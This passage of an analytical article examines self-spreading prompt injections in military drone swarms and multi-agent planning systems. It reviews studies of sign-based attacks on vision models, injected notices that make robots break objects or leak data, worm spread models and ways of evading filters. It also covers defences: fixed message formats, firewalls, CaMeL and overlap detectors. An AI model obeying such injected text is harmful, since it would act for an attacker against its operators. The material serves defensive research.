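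Several people told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control how the drones behave. That limit could become harder to keep in the contest's later stages, which include sharing information about targets and eventually everything from "launch to termination".

The competition was supposed to take six months but was still unfinished in November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends. Evaluators have tested the entries live, according to Executive Gov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, but neither article describes where the models run. In a separate announcement in August, NODA AI (2026) said it had won a $100 million Pentagon contract for its orchestration software. The company advertises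 that the software needs "no hardware onboard", which suggests that it doesn't put a new model on every drone, but the announcement doesn't mention language models.

Swarm Forge, one of the seven "pace-setting" projects in the January AI strategy, is a different programme under the Chief Digital and AI Office. Its requirements come closer to drones that talk to each other. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the office asked for swarms of at least four drones from more than one vendor, with AI agents that assign roles among the drones. It also asked for decentralised control, so that the swarm would survive the loss of any one drone.

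The office calls this "inter-agent collaboration", but DefenseScoop's account doesn't specify that the agents would be language models or that they would exchange words. Agents can also agree on roles by sending numbers. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 25 companies, including AeroVironment and Anduril, were to take part in a trial in June. The office does not appear to have published the results. The Pentagon has asked for a swarm that could use drones that exchange words, but there is no public evidence that it has flown one.

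### Swarms in the air and in simulation

In *SwarmGPT* (2024), researchers flew a centrally planned swarm of up to 20 small drones, which a language model choreographed to music. A base station sent each drone its position ten times a second, and the drones did not communicate with each other. The researchers computed the flight paths in advance, so the language model had finished its work before take-off and text that appeared during the performance could not have influenced the drones.

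Other systems give the model more to do during flight. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) converts commands such as "form a circle" into positions for the drones, using their live locations. It was tested with simulated swarms of 3, 10 and 30 drones. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, 2026) describes a central agent that observes the drones continuously and directs them through tool calls, so new data keeps entering its context. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) allocates reconnaissance routes among several drones and adds an onboard program that verifies the results.

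A central planner can be misled even if it reads no natural language from outside. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026), a model decides which ground sensors a simulated swarm should visit. An attacker who secretly alters the sensors' structured reports can redirect the swarm without tampering with the model or the drones. This is ordinary deception rather than prompt injection, and it can't copy itself. A final safety check detected none of the attacks but reduced the harm they caused by 37.5%, presumably because it limited what a bad plan could do.

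### Text that a camera reads

Many newer vision models can read signs, so an enemy can easily give text to a drone that runs one by putting up a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs that would change the decisions of vehicles run by such models, varying each sign's wording, colour, font, size and position. In one driving test, a model ignored a sign but obeyed the same text after the researchers changed the colours.

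In simulation, the attack succeeded up to 95.5% of the time against a system that tracks objects from the air and up to 72.8% against one that picks emergency landing sites for a drone. Against a real robotic ground vehicle, it succeeded at least 87% of the time. These are the attack's best results, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the vehicle's task and standing instructions. A military drone's instructions would be harder to obtain.

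None of these signs copied itself, and each test involved a single vehicle. But a sign can affect a swarm without copying itself. If ten drones film the same roof, all ten read the original text, much as the agents in *AgentWorm* all read the same web page. Because the drones don't relay the text to each other, it doesn't degrade along the way, and cutting the links between them doesn't stop them from reading it.

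### One robot's notice in another robot's plan

The best test of a central planner used simulated kitchen robots. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) gave up to three robots a joint task, such as putting food in the fridge. A single call to GPT-4o-mini received all the robots' observations and returned one action for each robot. The researchers then inserted an instruction to break two objects, disguised as a safety notice, into one robot's observations.

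In tests with two robots, Alice and Bob, a notice seen by Alice made Bob carry out a harmful action in all five runs, but a notice seen by Bob never affected Alice. Alice's observations came first in the model's input, and the model wrote Alice's action first. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that text can affect only robots listed after the one that sees it. With three robots, a notice seen by the first affected each of the others in three runs out of five, and one seen by the last affected neither of the others. If the result holds for other models, putting the drones most likely to meet enemy text at the end of the list would be an easy precaution.

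Bob also averaged more harmful actions than Alice (2.0 versus 0.6). An investigator looking for the robot that misbehaved would have picked Bob, though the text had entered through Alice. In 13 of the 30 runs with several robots, the team finished its normal task and also carried out every instruction in the notice, so a commander who checked only whether the mission had succeeded would not have detected the attack.

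Nagaraja and colleagues then gave each robot its own call to the model, with only its own observations. Bob did nothing harmful in any of five runs, but with so few runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about one half. When they repeated the original arrangement, Bob was affected in three of five runs, instead of all five as before.

The robots still shared a memory, and a more carefully designed text got into it in all five runs. The text presented the harmful act as a way to protect the food that Bob was handling. It appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four runs, but he acted on it in only one, after he had finished his own task and had nothing left to do. *Mind Viruses* also found that busy agents were harder to infect than idle ones, and a drone circling while it waits for orders may resemble an idle agent in this respect.

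The study probably overstates how easily such text gets in, because the researchers inserted it directly instead of having a camera read it. It also didn't test copying, since one central model read the notice and applied it to every drone. The 100% figure therefore measures the effect of a shared context, not p, the chance of infection at a hop.

### Robots that talk to each other

In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested robots that each had a language model and sent messages to the others. The researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, which the military runs. An attacker talked to one robot until it accepted a false protocol, which the robot then passed on in its messages. In the simulated scenarios, robots left their patrol areas, misused cameras in a hospital,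 or broke an escort formation around dangerous cargo.

In the fastest case, all the robots were under the attacker's influence after three rounds of messages. The study's "infectiousness" score reached 0.90 out of 1, but it is weighted, so this doesn't mean 90% of the robots became infected. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, to GPT-5.1.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of a worm spreading through a swarm, but the attacker could hold a conversation with the first robot, which an enemy of a military swarm could hardly do without capturing a drone or breaking into its radio link. The published procedure also chooses which robot receives the protocol next and allows repeated attempts, so the spread seems to have been more guided than a worm's would be.

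The robots were also not drones. No published experiment appears to have measured a self-copying instruction spreading from one drone to another, even in simulation.

### Relay and broadcast

Swarms can send messages in different ways, and the choice makes a big difference to how far an instruction gets. Suppose that ten talking drones take off, one of them is infected, and a clean drone that reads the text has a 30% chance of obeying it and passing on a working copy. (These numbers are invented.)

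In a relay, each drone writes only to the next one in a line. An infected drone at the front infects an average of 0.3 other drones directly and about 0.43 other drones in total (0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on). The text reaches the last drone in about 2 of every 100,000 flights.

In a broadcast, the other nine drones all read the first message, and an average of 2.7 become infected. If three become infected and each broadcasts the text once, the remaining six drones read it three more times, and each has about a 66% chance of becoming infected (1 − 0.7³). About four do, which leaves about two clean drones after two rounds.

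Both calculations assume that each infection attempt succeeds or fails independently. That is unrealistic for drones with identical software, especially if developers set the models to always choose the most likely next word, as Huang and colleagues did. If the text works on every drone or on none, it takes over the whole swarm in 30% of flights, whether the drones relay or broadcast, and the average number of new infections in the relay rises from 0.43 to 2.7. The relay's only advantage is then that the text takes nine messages to reach the whole swarm instead of one.

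Real drones would fall somewhere in between, because each sees different things and has a different task. Still, putting the same model on every drone would remove much of the safety benefit of using a relay.

### Short flights, slow radios and memory

Military drones often have little bandwidth, especially under jamming, but a worm can still spread quickly because its text is short. A 600-character instruction is about 4,800 bits, so a very slow link of 2,400 bits per second would carry it in two seconds. Nine relays would take 18 seconds, plus the time each model needs to write. Low bandwidth probably protects a swarm more by encouraging designers to use short, fixed-format messages, which have no room for the worm's text.

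Weight and battery power limit the size of the model a small drone can carry. A small model might copy an instruction badly, as GPT-3.5 did in Lee and Tiwari's experiments, and a short context window would push old messages out sooner. But small models can also be easy to infect.

A self-copying prompt could spread through a drone swarm during a 20-minute flight, although shorter missions leave less time for it. The fastest spread in Huang and colleagues' experiment took three rounds of messages, which a swarm exchanging messages every ten seconds would complete in half a minute. Twenty minutes would probably be too short for an operator to notice the problem and cut off the right drone.

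What happens after landing may matter more. If ground crews erase everything the models have written after each flight, the infection is removed and the enemy has to infect the swarm again next time. If the drones keep their notes, the infection carries over to the next flight. Even after the drones are erased, the injected text can return if their reports go into a shared data layer and an agent there uses them to write the next mission's briefing.

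The Swarm Forge requirements include some learning during missions, but DefenseScoop's examples are adjustments to target-recognition settings. These settings are numbers, so keeping them between flights would not preserve an injected sentence.

### Voting when some drones may lie

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to cope with members that send false information. The name comes from a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to be sure of reaching agreement when f of them are deceptive, which means that fewer than a third can be deceptive.

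Three drones can't reliably agree on an order if one of them is deceptive. If drone A tells B to go north and C to go south, C will report to B that A said south. B can't tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying about what it heard. Adding a fourth drone that is honest solves this, because the honest drones can compare three reports and follow the majority. The minimum swarm in the Swarm Forge trial, four drones, is therefore the smallest that could tolerate one deceptive member. Ten drones could tolerate three.

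(The bound applies to messages without digital signatures. If each drone signs its messages and nobody can forge a signature, the group can reach agreement with more liars in it. But an infected drone signs its own false reports correctly, and a majority vote about what is on the ground still needs a majority of honest voters.)

The proof holds however the deceptive members came to be deceptive, but it requires that they make up less than a third of the group, which can't be counted on when every drone runs the same model. Suppose an injected text has a 10% chance of working on each of ten drones. If the drones respond independently, more than three accept it only about 1.3% of the time. If they run the same model and all respond alike, all ten accept it 10% of the time and vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

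Using different models in a swarm helps only if each is fairly hard to fool. If each drone has a 30% chance of accepting the injected text, more than three of ten independent drones would accept it about 35% of the time, which is slightly worse than the 30% for identical drones. A mixed swarm of weak models is no safer by this measure, but its drones would disagree more often, which might alert an operator.

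A related method for groups of robots has each member discard the highest and lowest values it receives from its neighbours and average the rest. This works well against a single drone that reports an absurd position. But if most of the swarm has accepted the same false position, the method discards the accurate report from the drone that has not.

Swarm Forge's requirement for several vendors could reduce this problem if the vendors don't all build on the same language model. In the prize challenge, OpenAI's logo appeared on at least two of the successful entries, and a source told Bloomberg that the company would supply only its open-source model. Two competing products could therefore share a weakness, and an enemy could look for it in the public model.

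## Fixed-format messages compared with natural language between agents

Drones that exchange only numbers and codes can't pass an injected sentence to one another. Armed forces have used fixed-format messages for decades because they are short enough for a poor radio link and software can act on them without guessing what the sender meant. A force that wants to contain an injection worm could therefore start with standards it already has, at least on links that don't need natural language.

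### The standards in use

Link 16 is a jam-resistant radio network that lets NATO aircraft, ships and ground units share their picture of the battle in near real time. It uses J-series messages, each with its own number and layout. J3.2, for example, reports an air track, the estimated position and movement of one aircraft. A J-series message consists of blocks of 70 data bits, and the standard assigns those bits to fields such as altitude or identity. Even a block filled entirely with text would hold only ten characters.

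Variable Message Format is a more flexible standard. Its K-series messages can leave out fields the sender doesn't need and can travel over many kinds of link. The US government releases the full standard only to its employees and contractors, so outsiders can't easily check every field.

The US and NATO text formats are for orders and reports that both people and software have to read. Slashes separate the fields on each line, and many fields accept only listed entries. But lines for general text, amplification, narrative or remarks can hold whole paragraphs. NATO's older 16-line format for radio messages fixes even less. It prescribes the heading and the ending, and line 12 is the text.

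The more rigid systems also allow free text. Link 16 carries text messages, images and voice alongside its tracks, and Variable Message Format has a message type for free text. A network can therefore comply with these standards and still carry an injection.

### A track report, field by field

Cursor on Target is the easiest standard to show because its basic layout is public. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed it for the US Air Force. The Team Awareness Kit, a map app for soldiers, uses it. The example message reports a hostile vehicle, and its values are invented.

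| Field | Example | Meaning | Room for a sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2.0 | Version of the format | No |
| uid | TRK-0417 | Name of this track | Yes, any string will do |
| type | a-h-G-E-V | Real object, hostile, ground, equipment, vehicle | No, if software checks it against a list |
| how | h-e | A person estimated the position | No, with the same check |
| time | 09:30:00 | When the sender wrote the report | No |
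| start, stale | 09:30:00, 09:35:00 | When the report becomes valid and when it expires | No |
| lat, lon | 61.20415, 8.33127 | Position in degrees | No |
| hae | 412.0 | Height in metres | No |
| ce, le | 25.0, 40.0 | Horizontal and vertical error in metres | No |
| detail | "Engine running, crew outside" | Optional extras, including remarks | Yes |

(The three times also include the date.)

An engineer could keep sentences out of this message by replacing the identifier with a number and removing the detail section. However, removing that section would also remove any course, speed and call signs it holds. The Team Awareness Kit even uses this format for chat, putting the text in the remarks.

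### Room for words and a reader for them

An injected instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next only if the message has room for its words, or for others with the same effect, and a language model at the receiving end treats them as an instruction.

A field with 16 permitted values holds 4 bits, because 2⁴ is 16. A 500-character remark holds about 3,500 bits at 7 bits per character, so a sender would need 875 such fields to carry it.

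A numeric field can carry more information than a field limited to a short list of codes. A latitude with five decimal places, precise to about a metre, has 18 million possible values, and a longitude has 36 million. Together they can carry about 49 bits, or seven characters of text. An attacker could in theory spell out the whole remark in the coordinates of 72 false tracks.

But a model that reads 72 positions sees positions. It would have to know the code already, and the order to decode them would need its own free-text route into the model's context. Each infected agent would also have to write another 72 false tracks, which somebody would probably notice. (The numbers in *Thought Virus* did influence other agents, but only through sentences about them.)

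Short text fields are a harder case because they might have room for an ordinary injection but not for one that copies itself. A 20-character call sign holds 140 bits, which is enough for a brief order but probably not for one that also includes directions for copying itself.

A force doesn't have to close every link, since an outbreak dies out once each infected agent reaches few enough readers.

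### Freestone's case against natural language

Freestone (2026) argues in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines and that better models won't change this. The Australian Army published the study as Occasional Paper 41, but the views are Freestone's own.

He defines communication as an attempt to command, meaning to control somebody's behaviour without direct force. Human language evolved among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, so it leaves room for vagueness and deceit. It also relies on context. If a user asks an agent to book a flight for "next Wednesday", the agent has to guess which Wednesday. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer has to spell everything out. From the 1960s, programmers hoped to make programming languages so natural that anyone could use them, but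 these efforts failed, most often because of ambiguity.

Armies have learned the same lesson, with worse consequences. Freestone cites the Charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where officers misread vague orders. Standard order formats, brevity codes and reading messages back make military language somewhat more like a programming language.

This is a good argument about misunderstanding, but prompt injection is a different problem. The hidden line in the applicant's CV was clear, and a model that understood every order could still obey the wrong person. Freestone does cover this weakness, which he traces to mixing data and instructions in one prompt. He goes too far when he calls this mixing a break from all earlier software, since SQL injection depends on a similar confusion.

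His sixteen recommendations would keep agents out of most of the systems the Pentagon is building. He recommends that the Australian Army prohibit communication between agents, and that agents not issue orders or interact directly with command systems outside simulations and controlled tests. A person should approve any output that may lead to action. Where practical, users should write prompts in a fixed structure. Agents should also "back brief", or restate a task in their own words before starting it. He accepts that these measures reduce speed and flexibility, and that attacks remain possible even with restricted prompts.

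He would still allow agents to do low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, which carried the planted paragraph towards the planners in the captured-document example. His ban on communication between agents would stop the paragraph only if it also covered text that one agent stores and another reads later. Back briefing would help little here, because an agent can restate its user's order correctly and encounter the injection afterwards.

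### What words are for

A fixed format can report only what its designers foresaw. If a patrol finds a bridge that can carry cars but not tanks, and the format has only "open" and "closed", either code misleads the reader. Freestone himself notes that people can understand sentences nobody has used before if they know the words and the grammar.

Orders also need to convey intent, so that a subordinate can act sensibly when the plan fails. A code can name a hill and a time, but explaining that the purpose is to protect a road usually takes a sentence. Some intentions, such as avoiding casualties, go unstated because everyone has had the same training, but partners from different armies may not share them.

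Allies need natural language most when their systems share no message format. Researchers have tried to create a "battle management language", an unambiguous language for orders that both people and machines could use. According to Freestone, none yet works both between people and for machines. Until one does, an ally whose systems don't use the right standard can still send a message in natural language.

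### Turning sentences into fields

A converter between two agents can also let one write in natural language while the other receives only fixed fields. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues tested this in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), using assistants that deal with other companies' agents to book travel, find a home or buy insurance.

A language model turns the incoming message into a list of fields, such as price per night and star rating. Ordinary software checks every field and deletes anything the format doesn't permit. Names of hotels and airlines can't come from a fixed list, so the software replaces each with a label. If an attacker puts an instruction in a hotel's name, the assistant receives only "hotel_3". An attacker may well fool the model that converts the message, but the software still checks everything that model writes.

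A separate firewall removed needless detail from the user's personal data. The table shows travel-planning results with both firewalls in place, under attacks that tried to change the assistant's decisions or make it misuse its tools. Coverage is the share of the task's required parts that the assistant completed.

| Model | Attack success without (%) | Attack success with (%) | Coverage without (%) | Coverage with (%) |
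|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3 | 3.3 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6 | 2.3 | 90.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 91.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 94.3 | 98.1 |

With the converter alone, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 1.1% of the time and coverage was 94.5%. The converter therefore provided most of the protection against these attacks, with almost no loss of coverage. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the assistants often did better because the firewalls removed distractions.

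These models are from 2025, and newer ones would start from different rates. Travel information is also unusually easy to categorize. The formats for the three subjects had 112 to 217 fields each, and the method weakens when much of a message can't be put into categories. A track report should be easier to convert to a fixed format than a hotel offer, but an intelligence assessment would be much harder.

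In about three quarters of the remaining failures, the outside agent tried to sell the user something unnecessary. It proposed a real product in valid fields, and the assistant accepted it. A military equivalent would be a valid message proposing a plausible target that isn't worth a missile.

### Numbers and multiple-choice answers only

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter design that lets no outside text through. One agent reads the untrusted material but can't act. It may pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a preset list to a second agent, which makes the decisions.

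In a shopping test, the reading agent scored each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on how relevant it was. The buying agent saw the median of each score and the number of reviews. In another test, an agent had to repair software using a bug report that might contain an injection. The reading agent passed on the type of bug, the numbers of the suspect files and the lines to look at. A planning agent then examined a clean copy of the software and wrote repair plans in ordinary sentences.

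Those sentences were safe because the planner had never seen the bug report. Agents can therefore safely write to each other in natural language if none of them has read an outsider's text. A headquarters could let its planning agents write to each other freely while giving them only coded extracts from captured documents.

No attack succeeded against the protected agents in the three case studies, as the design guarantees, and Jacob and colleagues report that the agents stayed useful. The researchers did not try to stop false information, so a dishonest reviewer can still lower a score to 0, though one such review makes little difference when the median score is used.

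### CaMeL and sealed text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, allows free text but hides it from the model that plans the actions. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as an address or a summary. The program uses these values without showing them to the planning model.

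An injection could still change an envelope's contents, for instance by swapping one address for another. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Software checks these labels against a policy before any tool runs.

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, with comparable task performance. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on the same tests, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper proposes. The rerun connected CaMeL to the tests through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any data, so it does badly without a description of what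 a tool's output looks like.

This design doesn't stop the second model from copying an injected instruction into its summary. The instruction has no effect while the summary stays sealed, but if software saves the summary in a shared store, an unprotected agent may read the instruction there and follow it.

### When sealed text becomes an order

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. They set up a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database changed neither the database agent's program nor the coordinator's. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted order and also e-mailed the applicants'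 details to the attacker.

They call this "boundary laundering" and prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source is vulnerable to it, even if each agent is safe alone.

Their remedy gives each request two parts. One holds the instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other holds the data, which stays sealed. They tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

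| Protection | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9 |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2 |
| CaMeL in each agent and between agents | 0.0 |

Every attack that got past the separately protected agents was a case of boundary laundering. Success rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 and none on GPT-5.5, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the test's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5.

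The drop in performance was clearest on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and protecting the links between agents lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and protecting the links by another 0.85.

Most failures occurred because an agent had committed to a program before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when the data required one. In some cases a subordinate agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and its superior continued without detecting the change. Both faults would be serious in a planning staff, which has to react to surprises and know how old its information is.

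The guarantee also covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, where requests go down and answers come back up. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave exchanges between agents of equal rank and shared stores for future work, so the guarantee does not cover a shared data layer.

### How text gets back in

A message whose main fields all have a fixed format can still carry free text elsewhere. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that an attacker can hide instructions in a valid message's metadata, where filters that scan only the main content will miss them. Attachments can also carry instructions, because some vision models obey text that appears in a photograph, such as the words on a sign.

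A sender can also split text across several fields. Twenty-five tracks with 20-character names have room for 500 characters, and a model that reads the names in order may process them as one continuous sentence. A length limit on each name wouldn't prevent this. Lists of permitted words carry the same risk if a message can contain many of the words, because the sender can string them together. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a similar reason.

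Language models also don't read structured messages the way ordinary software does. JSON is a common layout in which punctuation marks where each field begins and ends. Software follows that punctuation exactly, but a model processes the message as one stretch of text and can mistake part of a value for a new field. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested values that imitated such structure. Attacks with a consistent structure succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, and even punctuation that ordinary software would reject could mislead the models. Stripping out punctuation reduced the success rate on JSON to 3% or less, but also removed web addresses and file paths that the agents needed.

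Structured messages are still safer than free-form ones. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections succeeded substantially more often in free-form tool output than in JSON or a similar format. A format that leaves text fields open lowers the chance of infection at each hop but can't eliminate it.

Agents may also turn codes back into prose, for example to write a briefing from a list of tracks. If the writing agent has seen only codes, and its table of meanings is trustworthy, the briefing can't contain an outsider's sentence. But if the agent has also read the original document, the injected instruction can bypass the fixed-format link and reappear in the briefing.

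### What a gateway can check

A gateway is software that filters messages at the boundary between two systems. A gateway that checks format can confirm that a message contains only allowed fields, that each number is in range and that each code is permitted. It should then build a new message from the approved values, because forwarding the original could let hidden data through. A digital signature can also confirm which system sent the message.

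None of this establishes that the message is true. A position that is wrong by 500 metres still fits the format, and an infected planner's signature is still valid. Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude fabricated data from their guarantee, and add that their converter may even make it more believable by removing pushy language that might have made an assistant suspicious. The false report about the Chinese ship also looked more reliable once it was in the standard format.

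*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the gap between valid format and correct meaning in the output of models that take customer orders. The best-scoring model got the meaning right in 83.0% of orders when the prompt merely requested the format and 81.3% when software enforced it, which is not a significant difference. The paper advises against letting a model's output trigger a transaction just because its format is valid.

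A gateway can check more than a message's format if it has other data to compare. If two reports one minute apart place the same truck at points 40 kilometres apart, the implied speed is 2,400 km/h, and software can reject them. The gateway can also compare a reported position with data from a second sensor. These checks catch crude false reports, but an enemy who knows the limits can stay within them.

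Gateways have more difficulty checking messages when they must accept several formats. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes "downgrade" attacks, in which the attacker forces a system to fall back on a format with looser fields. An alliance with old and new equipment will need such fallbacks, so its gateways should apply the strict field limits to every format. If a message must keep its free-text remarks, the format check can do little more than limit their length, and the defender has to rely on filters that look for malicious wording.

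### Which links could do without words

The link from a planner to a weapon should be the easiest to restrict to fixed-format messages, because the weapon needs only a few values. Links from radars and other sensors that produce tracks are similar. Drones that share only positions, fuel levels and roles don't need sentences either, and neither do routine counts of ammunition or vehicles. The main drawback of restricting these links is losing free-text remarks, which could instead go to a person on a separate channel that no agent reads.

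The case for a fixed format is less clear when a summarising agent reports to a planner. The summariser could send the type of event, its place and time, a confidence score and the number of the source document, so that an officer can open the original. This resembles the bug-report design. It would keep the enemy's words from reaching the planner, but it would also leave out any detail that has no code. A staff could try the format first on common events such as vehicle sightings.

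Captured documents and intercepted messages can't arrive in a format set by friendly forces, because the enemy writes them. Commanders will also need natural language to explain their intent, which is fairly safe if a person writes the explanation and much less so if an agent drafts it after reading outside reports. Exchanges with allies will need natural language wherever the two sides lack a common standard.

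Reports of something new also need natural language. A person could read such a report and fill in the fields of a fixed-format message, which would keep the original text away from the planning agents. But people could do this for only a tiny share of the text Maven takes in.

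## Tests of filters, warnings and origin labels

Links that have to carry free text need protection other than a fixed format. Researchers have tested some measures meant to detect copied text or make a model less likely to act on it. Other measures leave the model unchanged and limit what it can do after reading suspect text.

### Comparing a model's input with its output

A worm has to reproduce its own text, so an infected model's output overlaps with its input. Cohen and colleagues, who created Morris II, built a filter called Virtual Donkey to detect this overlap. Whenever an assistant drafts an e-mail, the filter compares the draft with each e-mail in the model's context on three standard measures. One counts shared runs of words, another also accepts near matches, and the last finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. A small classifier uses the highest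 score on each measure to determine whether to alert the user, who can still send the draft. The filter adds very little delay because it doesn't need a second language model.

Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the filter on 10,000 drafts, half of them infected. In the test, it caught every infected draft and flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. They got these figures by adjusting the threshold until the filter missed nothing, apparently on the test data itself. At its default threshold, the filter also caught every infected draft but flagged 2.8% of the clean ones.

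At the lower rate, a headquarters whose agents write 10,000 clean messages a day would get 150 false alarms a day. Checking them at a minute each would take two and a half hours. Almost all the alarms would be false, which teaches people to ignore them. If ten infected messages were sent on the same day and all were flagged, only one alarm in 16 would be real.

The filter performed worse on unfamiliar material. The table shows its results at the default threshold and the false alarms it raises when set to catch every worm.

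| Test material | Worms caught (%) | False alarms (%) | False alarms when catching every worm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron e-mails | 100 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Worm that makes the assistant talk like a cowboy | 100 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9 | 1.6 | 87.7 |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3 | 1.3 | 82.2 |
| Worms that open with other wording | 98.8 | 2.6 | 48.6 |
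| Original worm, Hillary Clinton's e-mails | 93.6 | 12.3 | 86.4 |

At the default threshold, the filter's results varied a lot with the choice of e-mails but little with the choice of worm. On the Clinton e-mails, the filter missed about one worm in 16 and would have raised 1,230 false alarms per 10,000 clean messages.

Military messages could push the false alarm rate up further because they repeat text on purpose. A brigade's order may quote the part of the division's order that concerns it, and staff build each situation report from the previous one. Both practices produce the kind of overlap that the filter flags as a worm. Software could exempt marked quotations, but then a worm could spread inside a quotation.

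The filter would also miss some worms. A translation agent changes nearly every word, so its output barely overlaps with its input even if the injected instruction survives intact. There is also little overlap when an agent rewords the instruction or shares a link to it. Cohen and colleagues did not test the filter against attackers who adapt to it, and they describe it as a way to make attacks harder rather than prevent them.

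### Names and marks

LLM Tagging, which Lee and Tiwari propose, puts the writer's name at the start of every message one agent sends to another. In their tests on GPT models, tagging alone reduced the success of attacks by only 5%. It worked much better in combination:

| Measure added to LLM Tagging | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request around other agents' messages | 16 |
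| Telling agents never to change the user's request | 3 |
| Marking other agents' text with a special symbol | 0 |

Marking alone had also stopped every attack when Lee and Tiwari first tried it. They then changed the formatting of their injected text to hide the effect of the symbol, and 76% of attacks succeeded. It is unclear whether they tested the combination of marking and tagging against this adapted attack. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that prompts found by automated search can get past such defences.

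A label that only names the sender gives little protection because agents need to act on their colleagues' messages. In the simulated chemistry laboratory, such a label would have correctly identified the manager as the sender of the dangerous order to the robot engineer. A label showing that the order began in an outside document would be more useful. It would have to stay with the content while several agents summarise it, and ordinary software would have to maintain it because an infected model might drop it.

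### A warning in the standing instructions

The warning in *Mind Viruses* is a short paragraph at the end of an agent's standing instructions. It says that some agents carry ideas that spread themselves, and that the agent should refuse any request from another agent to do something and pass it on to the next agent, and should help stop the spread. A language model wrote the paragraph in one attempt, and the researchers didn't refine it.

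This warning stopped nearly all spread in the chain experiment. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to remove the self-copying text from its instructions.

The researchers then searched for texts that could defeat the warning, testing them only on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried more than 150 texts over 15 generations. The model that rewrote the texts could read full transcripts of earlier attempts, including the warning. Only one text ever made the first hop, about 5% of the time, and none got further. Its request to be spread was much subtler than those in the other texts. The researchers' explanation is that a text needs clear copying instructions to keep spreading, and agents had been warned to look for such instructions.

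This search was fairly small. If the researchers ran each text three times, as they usually did, they made roughly 450 runs, far fewer than in the search behind *Share-Borne AI Virus*. *Mind Viruses* also acknowledges that a jailbreak (text that gets a model to disregard its rules) might defeat the warning.

In rare cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the prompt on. This stops the worm from spreading, but the action could still do harm, for example if it was to propose the wrong target.

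Armed forces would have another problem with this warning, because ordinary orders also take the form "do this and pass it on to your subordinate units." No variation of the experiment tested whether a warned agent would relay a legitimate order, so we don't know how often it would refuse. A force could limit the warning to requests that change an agent's own instructions, but an enemy could then write a worm that doesn't change them.

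### Rules that don't rely on the model

Zha and Wang designed a defence, RTW-A, that still works if the model follows every instruction it reads. It interrupts the sequence of saving, reading and acting that their own attacks use.

The software around the agents labels outside text as tainted, along with anything a model writes after reading it. The main rule is:

tainted file + model about to read it + model has high-risk powers → refuse the read

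High-risk powers include sending messages to other agents, writing to shared stores or trusted memory, and running programs. A model without these powers may read the file, and so may an ordinary program that returns only limited output, such as an error code.

Agents must read some outside text, such as a new e-mail. The software allows this first reading, but afterwards it blocks the model's high-risk actions or requires approval for them, though the model can still summarise and classify text. Agents can't edit their core instruction files. A note enters their trusted memory only if it fits a set format, comes from a permitted source and has an expiry date.

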